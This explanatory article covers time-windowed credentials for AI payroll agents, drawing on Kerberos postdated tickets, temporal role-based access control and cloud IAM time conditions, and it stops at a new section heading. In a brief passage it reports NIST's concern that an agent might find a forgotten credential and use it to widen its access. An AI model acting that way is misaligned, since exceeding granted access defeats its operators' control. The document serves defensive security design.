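# Agent credentials that work only during set processing windows

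## Batch agents, their credentials and the payroll cycle

A windowed credential is a key, password or similar proof of permission that a computer system accepts only during set periods. The idea suits software that works in batches. A program that prepares a payroll every two weeks needs access to salary records and a bank account for only a few hours each time. If its credential always works, a thief who copies it can use it at any hour. Security engineers call this standing access, meaning access that is available whether or not there is work to do. The alternative is to limit access to a processing window, a recurring period in which the program does its work and other systems accept its credential.

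Companies have begun to give such batches to AI agents. Workday, which makes personnel and finance software, describes its agents as assistants that run on large language models, answer questions and carry out multi-step tasks. Each agent has a set of skills, and each skill comes with tools. For an agent working with Workday, the tools are APIs, which let one program send requests to another.

A fixed script follows the same instructions in the same order each time. If a timesheet shows 90 hours for one week, the script either pays the 90 hours or halts, depending on what its programmer foresaw. An agent might look up the roster, compare earlier weeks and send the manager a question. Paychex's *Agentic AI in Payroll Operations* makes a similar distinction, saying that rule-based automation often breaks on unexpected cases, while an agent can recognise an unusual case and go ahead, flag it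 or pass it to a person. Paychex sells payroll services and has an interest in saying so, but the distinction is fair. The drawback is that while an engineer can read a script and list the requests it will send, nobody can do that reliably for an agent. The limits on what an agent can reach therefore have to come from outside it, and its credentials are one of the firmest.

Payroll is in one respect an odd job for an agent. HR Brew's *Workday announces new AI-powered capabilities powered by Sana acquisition* (2026) reports that Workday counts it as "deterministic" work, which has a start and an end, repeats, and has to come out right every time. That regularity also makes a window possible, because the company knows months ahead which day the agent will need access, however it does the job.

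### How an agent proves its right to use a system

An agent usually works through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The simplest credential for such an account is an API key, a long string of characters that the program sends with every request. A typical key works until someone cancels it.

OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for granting access, separates the issuer from the resource. The issuer is the service that creates credentials and controls their renewal, and the resource is the system the agent needs to use, such as a payroll database or a bank's payment service. The agent proves its identity to the issuer and receives an access token, which it presents to the resource. When the token expires, the agent can get a new one by proving its identity again or by sending the issuer a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain access tokens.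 Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds a copy.

Workday's *Agent Security*, a chapter of the company's administrator guide, describes how this works in a real product. When an administrator enables an agent's skills, Workday creates an account for the agent but leaves it switched off. It also generates a pair of cryptographic keys, registers the public key with the issuer and keeps the private key in a protected store. Activating the agent switches the account on, and Workday (2026) explains for its Payroll Agent that deactivating the agent switches the account off again. An administrator can do either at any time with a click.

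The same chapter describes two ways to run an agent. In delegate mode, the agent acts for a user who has asked for something, such as a day off. Workday allows only what the user's permissions and the agent's skills both permit, and the audit log records the agent and the user together. In ambient mode, the agent starts on a schedule or when an event triggers it. No user takes part, Workday checks only the agent's permissions, and the log records only the agent. Workday's *Setup Considerations* recommends a separate account for each mode to keep their permissions and logs separate.

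A scheduled batch agent is an ambient agent, which makes its credential more dangerous to lose. A thief could use that credential by itself, whereas a delegated request requires both the agent's token and a token from the user.

Short-lived tokens help less than one might expect. In Workday's delegate mode, access tokens last up to 60 minutes for Workday's own agents and four hours for outside agents, whose owners cannot currently change the duration. An agent running a six-hour job therefore has to fetch new tokens during the run, and an attacker gains more by stealing the credential it uses to fetch them, such as a refresh token or private key, than by stealing an access token.

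### One payroll run from start to finish

Take an invented company that pays 2,000 employees every two weeks, which is every 336 hours. An ambient agent does most of the work.

The payroll run begins with collecting hours, which takes up most of the two weeks. Intuit's *Get started with the Payroll AI*, a help page for the QuickBooks accounting software, describes an agent that gathers hours, overtime and tips by text message or through an app. Employees can correct their entries until a cut-off date. In February, Paychex (2026) announced automated time-and-attendance features, including one that scores each timecard against limits for things like missed punches. The software approves ordinary cards and sends only the exceptions to a person. These tasks require write access to timekeeping records, but not to anyone's bank details.

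Next the agent reads salaries, tax settings and deductions, calculates pay from the hours worked, and writes a draft payroll. The agent or a payroll clerk then compares the draft with earlier periods, looks into anything unusual and corrects any errors. A manager approves the result. The agent doesn't need write access during approval, and it is safer without it, because the manager's approval would be worthless if the agent could change the figures afterward.

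After approval, the agent builds a payment file, a list of accounts and amounts, and sends it to the bank. The bank has a cut-off for each payday, and wages are generally late if the file misses it. Sending the file takes minutes, but it moves the money and is the hardest step to undo. Tax filing follows on the tax authority's calendar. Mistakes are fairly common in tax filing and elsewhere in payroll. *ADP* (DeSilva, 2026), a Fortune article by the chief of operations at the payroll company ADP, cites a company survey in which 68% of payroll leaders reported penalties for noncompliance once or twice a year.

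The durations below are assumptions for the invented company.

| Step | What the agent must be able to change | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting hours | Timekeeping records | Most of the 336 hours |
| Calculating pay | Draft payroll | About two hours |
| Review and approval | Draft payroll, for corrections before the manager signs | About three hours, on and off |
| Sending the payment file | Bank's payment service | Minutes, within a final hour that leaves some slack |
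| Tax filing | Tax authority's filing service | Minutes, on a separate calendar |

The company runs calculation, review, approval and payment in one six-hour window, and gives the agent one credential for the payroll database and the bank's payment service. Hours come in through a separate account that cannot reach either system, and payroll staff file the taxes. Lano's *Moving past the chatbot*, a vendor's blog post that is more sketch than evidence, divides the work further into a chain of specialised agents, with a human check just before the agent that makes payments. If each agent in such a chain had its own credentials, only the last would need access to the bank.

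The agent needs its credential for six of the 336 hours in each pay cycle, or 1.8% of the time. With standing access, the credential would also work for the other 330 hours, when the agent has no use for it. Over a year of 26 runs, the agent needs the credential for 156 hours, and for about 8,600 hours it would be useful only to someone else. These figures measure how long the credential works, which is not the same as how much harm its misuse causes, because leaks are not spread evenly over time.

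### What payroll companies let agents do alone

The example agent does more by itself than most payroll agents now on sale, which typically find problems and propose fixes for a person to accept. ADP (2026) has agents that audit each payroll for unexpected variances and flag missing tax registration numbers. In ADP's global product, payroll teams review and approve the resulting corrections. Paychex's *WISE at Work* (2026) describes software that monitors the whole pay cycle for gaps, and reports that early customers corrected nearly 90% of the pay-rate and time errors it identified before the day of the run. That figure comes from Paychex itself and doesn't account for errors the software missed.

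Workday's *Payroll Agent Skills* describes an agent that answers questions about pay, estimates what a new minimum wage will cost, notifies workers who have not chosen how to receive their wages, and extends work calendars that are about to expire. Workday's *Meet Payroll Agent* (2026), a marketing sheet, also includes a mock-up in which the agent prepares a file of 14 payment lines to move old balances for three workers who changed companies. The user can then submit the file or share it for review. The balances come to $5,091.70 in one place and $5,091.80 in another, a discrepancy that a reviewer should catch. AI Magazine (2026) reports that Workday has people make the final decision in high-risk processes such as payroll.

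A few products let an agent run payroll. According to Intuit's help page, its agent saves a draft and runs the payroll once the owner approves. Accounting Today's *Intuit launches QuickBooks Workforce for HCM, payroll* describes the agent more broadly, as one that can "run payroll on behalf of the business owner". Businesses that use AutoPayroll are not eligible for the agent. Outside assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT can prepare and run payroll in Gusto, a payroll provider, but the user must confirm every write before it takes effect. Users also choose which read and write permissions to grant. Gusto applies the same choice to every company a user connects, but makes payroll actions available only for some of those companies.

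Paychex gives the most explicit reasoning about which tasks an agent may do alone. It sorts tasks by how serious a mistake would be and how much time remains to fix it. An agent may catch duplicate payments alone, because hours or days remain before anything posts. It may also check benefit deductions if a person reviews the results before the pay cycle closes. Tax filings and retroactive pay changes require approval first, because some of them are irreversible once submitted. People handle final paychecks for dismissed employees. Paychex expects that after several consistent pay cycles, some tasks that needed approval can become ones that the agent performs and a person reviews. Agents would then have more write access than they do today.

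How much a human approval limits the harm from a stolen credential depends on where the software checks for the approval. If the bank's service refuses any payment file without a second person's sign-off, a thief who has only the agent's credential cannot pay anyone. If the confirmation is only a prompt in the agent's interface, the thief can bypass it by sending requests straight to the API. Even when the bank's service enforces the sign-off, the thief can still read 2,000 people's salaries and bank details.

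### NIST on long-lived keys

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether the data that identify an agent should be fixed or last only as long as a task. It put these questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo draw on the replies in a NIST blog post, *Back to the Future*. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* dates the post to 27 August.

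Fisher and Galluzzo say people give agents long-lived keys because it is often the fastest way to get something working. They object that a static API key does not prove who is calling and tends to give access to everything the API offers. A long-lived bearer token can carry some limits on its use, but anyone who obtains it can present it. Agents carry these credentials across networks and tools, and people leave them unencrypted in configuration files, notes and logs. The post calls the resulting incidents numerous and substantial but gives no count.

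None of that is unique to AI, as NIST acknowledges, but agents add speed and unpredictability. An agent may try several routes to a goal, come across a forgotten credential, and use it to gain more access. At the example company, the payroll agent's key sits unused in a configuration file for 330 of every 336 hours, within reach of the company's other agents as well as outside thieves.

The paper also describes a risk of relying on human approval that it calls consent fatigue. A user who gets too many requests starts to click "allow" without reading them. One sign-off every two weeks is unlikely to cause this, but confirming every write might if the agent writes often.

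They recommend using existing standards. Tokens should be short-lived, narrow in scope and valid only for a particular resource. Where possible, the sender should also have to prove possession of a matching cryptographic key, so that a copied token is useless by itself. They add that many agents exist only briefly, and that not everyone who deploys them realises their credentials should be just as short-lived. This advice doesn't quite fit a payroll agent, which stops after six hours but returns 330 hours later to do the same job with the same permissions. The company could destroy the agent's credential after every run and issue a new one for the next, or keep it and have the payroll database and the bank refuse it between runs.

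## What it means for a credential to be inactive outside its window

The payroll database and the bank can refuse a credential between runs only if they have an exact rule to apply. Suppose the company attaches a set of windows to the agent's credential, each with a start and an end. A resource then accepts the credential at time *t* only if *t* falls within one of those windows and nobody has revoked the credential. If *W* stands for all the moments inside the windows, and *r* for the moment of revocation (infinitely late if it never happens), acceptance requires

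*t* ∈ *W* and *t* < *r*.

Both conditions must hold, but they are not enough on their own, because the resource still checks permissions and anything else it checks for any credential. A window includes its start time but not its end time, so a window from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. is closed at exactly 3 p.m.

Every resource that matters has to reject the credential outside its window. If the bank does this but the payroll database does not, the agent can still access 2,000 people's salaries at any time.

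### Dormant, disabled, expired and revoked

A resource may refuse a credential for several reasons, and only some of them are temporary.

| State | Why the credential does not work | Can it work later? |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet issued | It does not exist | Yes, once the issuer creates it |
| Dormant | Its window is closed, and another lies ahead | Yes, when the next window opens |
| Disabled | An administrator switched off the credential or its account | Yes, if an administrator switches it back on |
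| Expired | Its last window has ended | No, the issuer has to create a new one |
| Revoked | The issuer or an administrator cancelled it for good | No, nobody can restore it |

Dormancy is the only one of these states that can end without anyone deciding to end it. A thief who copies a dormant credential can wait for its window to open and then use it, because theft doesn't change the credential's state unless someone reports it.

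The terms vary from system to system. NIST's glossary entry *Key states* lists pre-activation, active, suspended, deactivated, compromised and destroyed. Suspended is the closest to dormant, although a suspended key doesn't normally follow a schedule. According to ServiceNow's product guide *Key Management Framework key lifecycle states*, a suspended key can return to service only when no other key is active for the same purpose. Digital certificates have a similar state called a certificate hold. *X509RevocationReason.cs*, a source file in Microsoft's .NET, describes it as a temporary suspension that can end in a return to service or in permanent revocation. Certificates for public websites cannot be put on hold, because the industry's rules, which Mozilla quotes on its wiki, forbid it.

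The definition also distinguishes windowed credentials from short-lived tokens and rotated keys. A short-lived token works for one interval, usually starting when the issuer creates it, and then expires. Its expiry does not restrict when the issuer may create another, so an agent that can fetch a one-hour token at any time of day in effect has standing access. A windowed credential may be years old but still works only during its windows. Key rotation replaces an old key with a new one, but there is always a key that works.

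Just-in-time access starts with an event, whereas a window starts at a scheduled time. *Generalized Temporal Role Based Access Control Model (GTRBAC) Part I* (Joshi, Bertino and colleagues, 2001) makes a similar distinction between periodicity constraints, which fix when access starts and ends, and duration constraints, which fix only how long it lasts and need something else to trigger it. In the paper's hospital example, a part-time nurse may use the day-duty role for three hours after another nurse has started using it. Just-in-time access is triggered in the same way, while the payroll window opens at 9 a.m. whether or not the agent has anything to do.

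### Postdated tickets in Kerberos

This problem arose with batch jobs long before AI agents. On 14 June 1988, Zalman Stern of Carnegie Mellon University wrote to the mailing list for Kerberos, a system developed at MIT for proving identity over a network. In *"Postdated" tickets?*, Stern (1988) asked whether a user could get a ticket valid only between two future times, such as 10 and 20 hours ahead, and whether this would create any inherent security problem. Stern was thinking of jobs in a batch queue like *at*, the Unix command that runs a job at a chosen time. These jobs would need an authenticated connection to a file service. Stern also suggested sending the times over an authenticated connection so that eavesdroppers would not know when the ticket would work, which Stern thought "might increase security slightly".

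A Kerberos ticket is a credential for one resource. The issuer, called the key distribution center (KDC), gives the client a ticket and a temporary session key. It encrypts the ticket with a key it shares with the resource, so the client cannot alter the times inside. To use the ticket, the client must also send a fresh timestamp encrypted with the session key. A copied ticket is useless without the session key, so a ticket is not a bearer token. But a queued job needs both, so a thief who broke into the queue would probably find them together.

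*An Access Control Model Supporting Periodicity Constraints and Temporal Reasoning* (Bertino, Bettini and colleagues, 1998) gives the typical life of a Kerberos ticket as 8 to 24 hours. An ordinary ticket with a 20-hour life would have covered Stern's job, but it would also have been usable during the 10 hours it waited in the queue before the job began.

Kohl and Neuman (1993), in *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)*, a technical specification also known as RFC 1510, described a solution. They too used the example of a batch system, and warned that valid tickets held in a queue are exposed to theft for longer. A postdated ticket works as follows:

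1. When the user submits the job, the client asks the KDC for a ticket, selects the postdating option and gives a future start time. Without that option, the KDC answers a future start time with an error.
2. The KDC compares the start time with local policy, since an administrator may prohibit some kinds or ranges of postdating. If the time is acceptable, the KDC writes it into the ticket and sets a flag marked INVALID. Every resource must reject a ticket that carries this flag.
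3. The ticket stays in the queue. Kohl and Neuman call it "dormant".
4. Once the start time has passed, the client sends the ticket back to the KDC and asks for validation. The KDC will not validate it early, and can consult a "hot-list" of tickets that people have reported stolen.
5. If the ticket passes, the KDC returns one that resources will accept until its end time. If someone has reported it stolen, the KDC refuses, and the ticket never becomes usable.

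The revised *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)*, RFC 4120 (Neuman, Yu and colleagues, 2005), kept this design almost word for word. In the 1993 text, the KDC will "usually" issue a postdated ticket in invalid form, and the 2005 text drops the "usually". The revision also allows for clocks that disagree, typically by up to about five minutes. The KDC treats a start time within that allowance as the present, unless the client has asked for postdating.

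The second check sends every ticket back to the issuer, giving it a last chance to stop a stolen one. If the ticket had only a start time, a thief could steal it on Monday, wait until Thursday and present it directly to the resource, which would accept it. Checking with the issuer also means that individual resources don't need to keep their own lists of stolen tickets. But the check stops a thief only if someone notices the theft and reports it before the ticket is validated. Otherwise, a thief with the ticket and its session key can have the ticket validated as easily as the real job can. After that, reporting the theft won't stop the resource from accepting the ticket until it expires.

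A postdated ticket meets the definition of a windowed credential, but it has only one window. The payroll company would need 26 tickets a year, or a rule that repeats the window.

### Roles that follow a calendar

By the 1990s, the commercial database system Ingres could let someone read a table from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., Tuesday to Thursday. But according to Bertino, Bettini and colleagues, it could not give that permission a start or expiry date. Their model added both, along with a notation for repeating periods.

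*TRBAC* (Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari, 2001) applies the notation to roles. A role is a named set of permissions needed for a job, such as "night doctor" or "payroll run". An administrator assigns users to the role, and they get its permissions by activating it in a session. In temporal role-based access control (TRBAC), the system also enables and disables the role on a schedule, and users can activate it only while it is enabled. *TRBAC* defines a user as a human being or "an autonomous agent", so the payroll agent fits the model without changes.

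TRBAC applies the time limit at a later step than Kerberos does. A Kerberos ticket proves the client's identity, so an invalid ticket fails at authentication. Under TRBAC, the payroll agent could still prove its identity and log in on a closed day, but it would have no payroll permissions. In both cases the agent can't reach the payroll records, provided that under TRBAC it has no other role that gives access to them.

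The schedule takes the form of a periodic expression, which has one part for the starting points and another for the duration. Suppose the example company's pay cycles begin on Monday 4 January 2027, and its window runs from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. on the second Thursday of each cycle. The window is then

all·Fortnights + {11}·Days + {10}·Hours ▷ 6·Hours.

"All·Fortnights" selects every two-week cycle. "{11}·Days" selects the eleventh day of each cycle, which is the second Thursday. "{10}·Hours" selects the tenth hour of that day, which starts at 9 a.m. because hours are numbered from 1. The triangle separates the starting point from the length, which is six hours. A pair of dates, here [1/4/2027, ∞], limits the whole expression. The first two windows fall on 14 and 28 January, and the infinity sign means there is no last window.

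The standard units do not include fortnights, but the 1998 paper by Bertino, Bettini and colleagues includes a function for building new units. If the company numbers its days from 4 January, generate(1; Days; (14)) groups them into fourteens, starting at day 1. *Mining Hierarchical Temporal Roles with Multiple Metrics* (Stoller and Bui, 2018) uses a four-week unit called a Quadweek and selects its first and third weeks, which would work equally well here. Weeks of the month would not work, because each unit must divide exactly into the one above it and most months do not contain a whole number of weeks.

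A computer can turn the expression into arithmetic. If the hours are numbered from midnight at the start of 4 January, the window is open when dividing the hour's number by 336 leaves a remainder of 250 to 255, which gives the intended six hours in every 336. The calculation assumes that every day has 24 hours, so where the clocks go forward in spring, the window would move to 10 a.m. local time unless the company adjusted it.

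The expression does nothing until a rule refers to it. A TRBAC rule combines the dates, the periodic expression, a priority and an action, which either enables or disables a role. The company needs two rules:

- from 4 January 2027, during the payroll window, enable the payroll role;
- from 4 January 2027, during the 330 hours after each window, disable the payroll role.

The second rule is easy to forget, but without it the role would switch on at 9 a.m. on 14 January and stay on, because a role in TRBAC keeps its status until something changes it. *Security Constraints in Temporal Role-Based Access-Controlled Workflows (Extended Version)* (Combi, Viganò and Zavatteri, 2015) avoids the problem by assuming that such rules come in complementary pairs.

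If one rule enables a role and another disables it at the same moment, the rule with the higher priority applies. If their priorities are equal, the role is disabled. A role can also depend on another role through a trigger, such as one that enables the approving manager's role two hours after the agent's. Badly written triggers can contradict each other, as when a rule disables a role whenever something enables it, so Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari provide a fast check that accepts only sets of rules with one clear outcome.

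A security officer can override the calendar at any time, because manual requests have the highest priority by default. Under the formal rules, however, a manual request takes effect once, while the calendar repeats its "enable" action in every hour of the window. If the officer disables the whole payroll role at 11 a.m., the calendar switches it back on an hour later. An exception against a named user lasts through later windows until someone lifts it, so an officer who suspects the agent's credential should block the agent by name or revoke the credential.

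### Enabled and active roles

TRBAC controls whether a user may start using a role, but is less clear about a user who has already started. *A Generalized Temporal Role-Based Access Control Model*, or GTRBAC (Joshi, Bertino and colleagues, 2005), distinguishes enabled roles, which users may activate, from active roles, which somebody is using. A role that users may not activate is disabled. As Combi and colleagues point out, a role must be enabled to be active, but it can be enabled without anyone using it.

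In the payroll example, the role becomes enabled at 9 a.m. and active when the agent opens a session a few minutes later. If the agent closes its session while the manager reviews the draft, the role returns to enabled, and the agent can activate it again to make corrections. At 3 p.m. the role becomes disabled even if the agent is still using it. In the 2001 version of GTRBAC, however, a role became disabled when its last user stopped using it, which would have shut the agent out during the review until something enabled the role again.

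The distinction allows limits on use within a window. GTRBAC can cap the total time a role is active, which the 2001 report by Joshi and colleagues compares to the minutes on a calling card. It can also cap the length of each session, like a parking limit, and the number of activations. The payroll agent might have a six-hour window but only four hours of active use, with no session longer than two hours.

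### Hard cases

The first problem with this definition is that an access token can outlast the window. Suppose the agent uses its private key at 2:59 p.m. to obtain a token that lasts an hour. At 3 p.m. the issuer stops accepting the key, which is then inactive, but the payroll database continues to accept the token until 3:59. The token is also a credential, so it fails the definition for 59 minutes, in effect extending the six-hour window by 16%. Workday gives outside agents four-hour tokens, which could keep working for almost four hours after the window closes. The issuer can prevent this by setting each token to expire at its usual time or at the close of the window, whichever comes first. Kerberos similarly sets a ticket's end time to the earlier of the time requested and the time that local policy allows.

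A refresh token can outlast the window and still count as inactive, provided the issuer refuses to exchange it for an access token until the next window. If the issuer will exchange it sooner, the agent has standing access, however short-lived the access tokens are. The same test applies to the agent's private key.

A Kerberos renewable ticket resembles a refresh token. The client must renew it before each short expiry, up to a final limit, and the KDC can check its hot-list at every renewal. Neuman and colleagues consider this less risky than repeatedly requesting new short-lived tickets, which would require the client to have long-term access to its secret key. However, a renewable ticket could not sit unused between two payroll runs, because the KDC will not renew it once it has missed a renewal.

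Open sessions are harder to classify. Suppose the window closes at 3 p.m., and the agent connects to the bank at 2:50 and sends a payment file over the same connection at 3:10. The bank may have checked the credential only at 2:50. Neuman and colleagues note that many applications use Kerberos this way, so the proof of identity covers only the start of the connection. It makes more sense to count every request as a fresh use of the credential. If only the first check counted, a connection opened in the last minute of the window could stay useful for days. The bank then has to check the time at each request or end the session at 3 p.m., as GTRBAC does when it disables an active role. How to handle a half-finished payment file is a separate question.

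The agent, or a thief using its credential, could also get around the time limit by creating a second credential during the window. For example, an account that can create API keys could make one at 10 a.m. with no time limit, and that key would keep working after the original credential goes dormant at 3 p.m. A definition that covers one credential at a time cannot rule this out, so the company also needs to require that any credential obtained through a windowed one work only within the same windows.

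Postdated tickets themselves can break that condition. A Kerberos client normally gets its tickets by presenting a master ticket, called a ticket-granting ticket. If the master ticket has the MAY-POSTDATE flag, the client can use it to request tickets that start later. The new ticket normally cannot last longer than the master's remaining life, but it can start after the master expires. A client whose master ticket has two hours left could get a two-hour ticket for the following week, if local policy allowed it. The flag is off by default, and the KDC may limit how far ahead a ticket can start.

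The last case is a window that recurs with no end date, and it passes the test. The payroll expression above ends in infinity, so the agent's credential never expires, even though it meets the definition by working for only six hours in every 336. Someone who copied it in January 2027 could still use it in 2037, after roughly 260 windows, unless the company had revoked it. Replacing the infinity sign with a date would fix this. If the company chose 31 December 2027, the credential would have 26 windows, the last on 30 December, and would then expire, so somebody would have to decide whether to issue another.

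## Where and when the time check is made

Some software has to compare the time with the payroll window and refuse the credential when the window is closed. This check should be outside the agent's own program, because a thief who copies the credential can use it without running that program. The company can put the check in the credential itself, the resource's access policy, the issuer, a scheduler that controls the agent's account, or the cryptographic keys the agent uses. These five places differ in what a thief with a copy can do outside the window, who can change the schedule, what happens when a component fails, and whether the schedule can repeat.

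### Dates written into the credential

The simplest method is to write the window's start and end into the credential, as a postdated Kerberos ticket does. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), short pieces of data that the issuer signs so that changes can be detected. A JWT can carry a "not before" time (nbf) and an expiry time (exp), both given in seconds since the start of 1970 UTC.

Suppose the example company is in London, where winter time is the same as UTC. For the window on 14 January 2027, the check works as follows:

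1. The issuer creates a token with an nbf of 1799917200, which is 9 a.m., and an exp of 1799938800, which is 3 p.m. It signs the token and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent attaches the token to every request it sends to the payroll database.
3. The database verifies the signature and compares both times with its own clock. It refuses the token before nbf, and from exp onward.

Authlib's *RFC7519*, the documentation for a software library that handles these tokens, repeats the standard's rule that a token stops being acceptable "on or after" its expiry time. If the window is closed from 3 p.m. onward, the token's expiry time can therefore be exactly 3 p.m. X.509 certificates, which websites and many programs use to prove their identity, have similar dates called notBefore and notAfter. A certificate is still valid during the notAfter second, so its notAfter time for this window should be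 2:59:59 p.m.

Tweedale (2019), in *Certificates need not be limited to the CA’s validity period*, notes that the certificate standard defines validity as the period in which the issuer commits to maintaining information about the certificate's status. The definition does not mention the dates on the issuer's own certificate. The company should therefore put the window's dates on the agent's certificate and not rely on the issuer's certificate expiring first.

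A resource that checks both dates will reject a stolen copy outside the window, but not every resource checks both. The JWT standard makes both dates optional, and sergiodxa's *How toValidate exp, iat, and nbf in JWTs* describes a library that checks the expiry date (exp) automatically but leaves the start date (nbf) to the programmer. If the payroll database relied on that library alone, a token issued on 4 January for the run on 14 January would work immediately.

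Only the issuer can choose a token's dates, and even the issuer can't change them after signing it. This stops a thief from extending the window, but it also means the company can't close the window early without a separate way to revoke the token. No other component has to act at 3 p.m. for the token to expire, so the database will reject it even if the issuer has crashed.

A JWT can be issued before its window opens, but it covers only one window. If the company creates a whole year's tokens in January and stores them together, a thief who finds the store gets the tokens for every window of the year. Creating each token just before its run avoids this.

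### A time condition in the resource's policy

The company can also attach the window to the agent's permission. Suppose the payroll database is a table in DynamoDB, a database service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The following policy, attached to the agent's role, allows access during the first window:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": ["dynamodb:GetItem", "dynamodb:Query",
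               "dynamodb:PutItem", "dynamodb:UpdateItem"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-2:111122223333:table/Payroll",
    "Condition": {
      "DateGreaterThanEquals": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2027-01-14T09:00:00Z"},
      "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2027-01-14T15:00:00Z"}
    }
  }]
}
```

AWS publishes a sample policy of the same form, but it uses "DateGreaterThan" for the start, which would exclude 9 a.m. exactly, so the version here uses "DateGreaterThanEquals". The "Z" stands for UTC, so in summer the London window would start at 08:00Z.

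When a request arrives, AWS first identifies the account that sent it. It then collects facts about the request, which AWS says always include the date and time, and compares them with the policy. This statement grants access only if both date conditions hold.

The policy restricts the agent only if nothing else grants the same access. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, permissions from policies attached to an account and to a resource add up, so one forgotten policy without a time condition would let the agent access the table all year. An explicit "Deny" is safer because it overrides any "Allow", but it is easy to write incorrectly. *Demo Policy with Conditions*, from the training company KodeKloud, has a single Deny statement that applies only if the time is both before 09:00 and after 17:00 on the same day, which is impossible, so it never denies anything. A correct version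 needs one Deny for the time before the window and another for the time after it.

An AWS policy cannot express "every second Thursday", because date conditions take complete dates and times, without wildcards or variables (*IAM JSON policy elements*). The company would have to write 26 Allow statements a year or have a program replace the start and end dates before each run.

Google's cloud service can express a weekly schedule. Google Cloud's *Attribute reference for IAM Conditions* lists functions that extract the hour, weekday or month from the time of a request, in any time zone. The following condition is true on Thursdays from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. in London:

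```
request.time.getDayOfWeek("Europe/London") == 4 &&
request.time.getHours("Europe/London") >= 9 &&
request.time.getHours("Europe/London") < 15
```

It opens every Thursday, however, which gives the agent 12 hours of access every two weeks when it needs six. The reference lists no remainder function for selecting alternate weeks, so an exact schedule has to name each date. That is feasible because the company needs 26 conditional grants a year, and Google Cloud's *Overview of IAM Conditions* advises against more than 100 in one policy.

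Oracle's *Time-based access control for IAM policies* (2021) announced similar limits by month, weekday and hour. Microsoft's Active Directory, which many companies use to manage accounts on their own networks, has a logon-hours setting with one on-off value for each of the 168 hours in a week. It can't select alternate weeks either. The setting controls only logging on, so a session already open at closing time may continue unless another setting ends it.

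Two example conditions in Google's documentation contain mistakes. The first is meant to be true from 9:30 a.m. onward, but it requires the hour to be at least 9 and the minute to be at least 30, so it would reject a request at 10:05. The second is meant to end access at 5 p.m., but it accepts any hour up to and including 17, so it stays true until 5:59 p.m., as Google Cloud's *Configure temporary access* explains. The same mistake in the payroll condition would add an hour to a six-hour window, so the company should test its policy a minute before and after each boundary. Google Cloud's *Configuring time and day access conditions* describes a function that avoids both problems by comparing the whole time of day with a range. It is available for some web applications and remote connections behind Google's access proxy.

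If a resource's policy is correct, a thief can't use a copied credential there until the next window opens. But anyone who can edit the policy can change the schedule. On Google Cloud, that includes project and organisation administrators and anyone with the Security Admin role. The agent must not have such a role, because someone who stole its credential could remove the time condition during one window and keep access after it closes.

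If AWS cannot find a value that a condition needs, the condition usually counts as false. An Allow statement then grants nothing, which is safe, but a Deny statement doesn't apply, which may be unsafe. Google applies a deny rule when it cannot evaluate the rule's condition, but these conditions can test only resource tags, so the rules cannot deny access by time.

The company can write such policies for its own database, but for the bank it depends on whatever time restrictions the bank offers.

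### An issuer that creates tokens only during the window

The company can instead leave the calendar to the issuer and have it create only short-lived tokens:

1. At 9 a.m. the agent proves its identity to the issuer with a long-lived secret.
2. The issuer checks the payroll calendar and refuses if the window is closed.
3. If the window is open, the issuer creates a token that lasts 15 minutes or until 3 p.m., whichever is sooner.
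4. The database and the bank check the token's signature and expiry time. They don't need the calendar.
5. The agent asks for another token before the current one expires, so it uses about 24 in a full run.

The issuer can follow any schedule its software can calculate, such as six hours every two weeks. Its administrators can change the schedule in one place for every resource that relies on its tokens. A stolen access token works for at most 15 minutes. Someone who steals the long-lived secret can't get tokens from the issuer until the next window, but can then request them just as the agent does.

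If the issuer fails, the agent receives no new tokens and the run stops within 15 minutes, which is inconvenient but safe. A partial failure can be worse. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports a case from a business AI platform in live use, where a gateway was supposed to confine each session to one workspace. When it couldn't, it silently gave the session wider access. No attacker was involved, and the engineers fixed the fault by making the gateway refuse the request. An issuer that cannot load its calendar could fail the same way by treating a missing schedule as no restriction.

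Restricting the issuer doesn't help if the resource also accepts credentials that bypass the issuer. Suppose an engineer created a permanent API key for the payroll database during testing, and the database still accepts it. A thief with that key can send requests straight to the database during all 336 hours of the cycle, because the issuer's calendar doesn't apply to them. The company has to delete such keys or make the resource reject them.

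AWS's temporary credentials include an issue time, which policies can check as "aws:TokenIssueTime". If the company adds that name to the "DateGreaterThanEquals" line of its policy, again with 9 a.m. on 14 January, the table will accept only tokens issued since the window opened. According to AWS, requests made with long-term access keys carry no issue time, so the condition is false and the policy grants them nothing. A Deny for tokens issued before 9 a.m. would not block long-term keys, because a missing issue time doesn't match that condition either.

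If a bank offers only a permanent key, the company could keep it in a gateway, a separate program that checks the calendar and adds the key to each request it forwards. The agent never holds the key, so it can't leak it. But anyone who takes the key from the gateway can use it at any hour. Tallam cites a healthcare company that ran nine agents for 90 days with similar programs supplying their credentials. Automated security tests there still found four high-severity problems.

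### The secret that obtains the first token

At 9 a.m. the agent has no token, so it needs some other proof of identity to get one. If that proof is a password in a configuration file, anyone who reads the file during the 330 idle hours can request tokens when the window opens.

One improvement is to use a private key in a protected store that signs messages without releasing it. A thief would then need continued access to the store, whereas a password only has to be copied once.

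The company can also avoid storing a secret by having the cloud platform identify the agent's machine. When AWS delivers temporary credentials to a server it runs for a customer, it records the server's private network address and the network it is on. A policy can require later requests to come from that address and network, so copied credentials don't work elsewhere. AWS warns against checking the address alone, because different private networks can use the same addresses. For programs on AWS's Lambda service, which starts them on demand, a policy can require that a request come from one particular program.

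These methods prove which machine or program is requesting credentials, but another program on the same machine may be able to obtain them too. The payroll agent should therefore have a machine to itself. If the company also starts that machine just before each run and deletes it afterward, AWS has no machine to deliver credentials to between runs.

Something must still be able to start the machine at any time, and the private key is always in its store. The company therefore can't eliminate all standing access, but it can keep what remains away from the agent and out of ordinary files.

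### A scheduler that switches the account on and off

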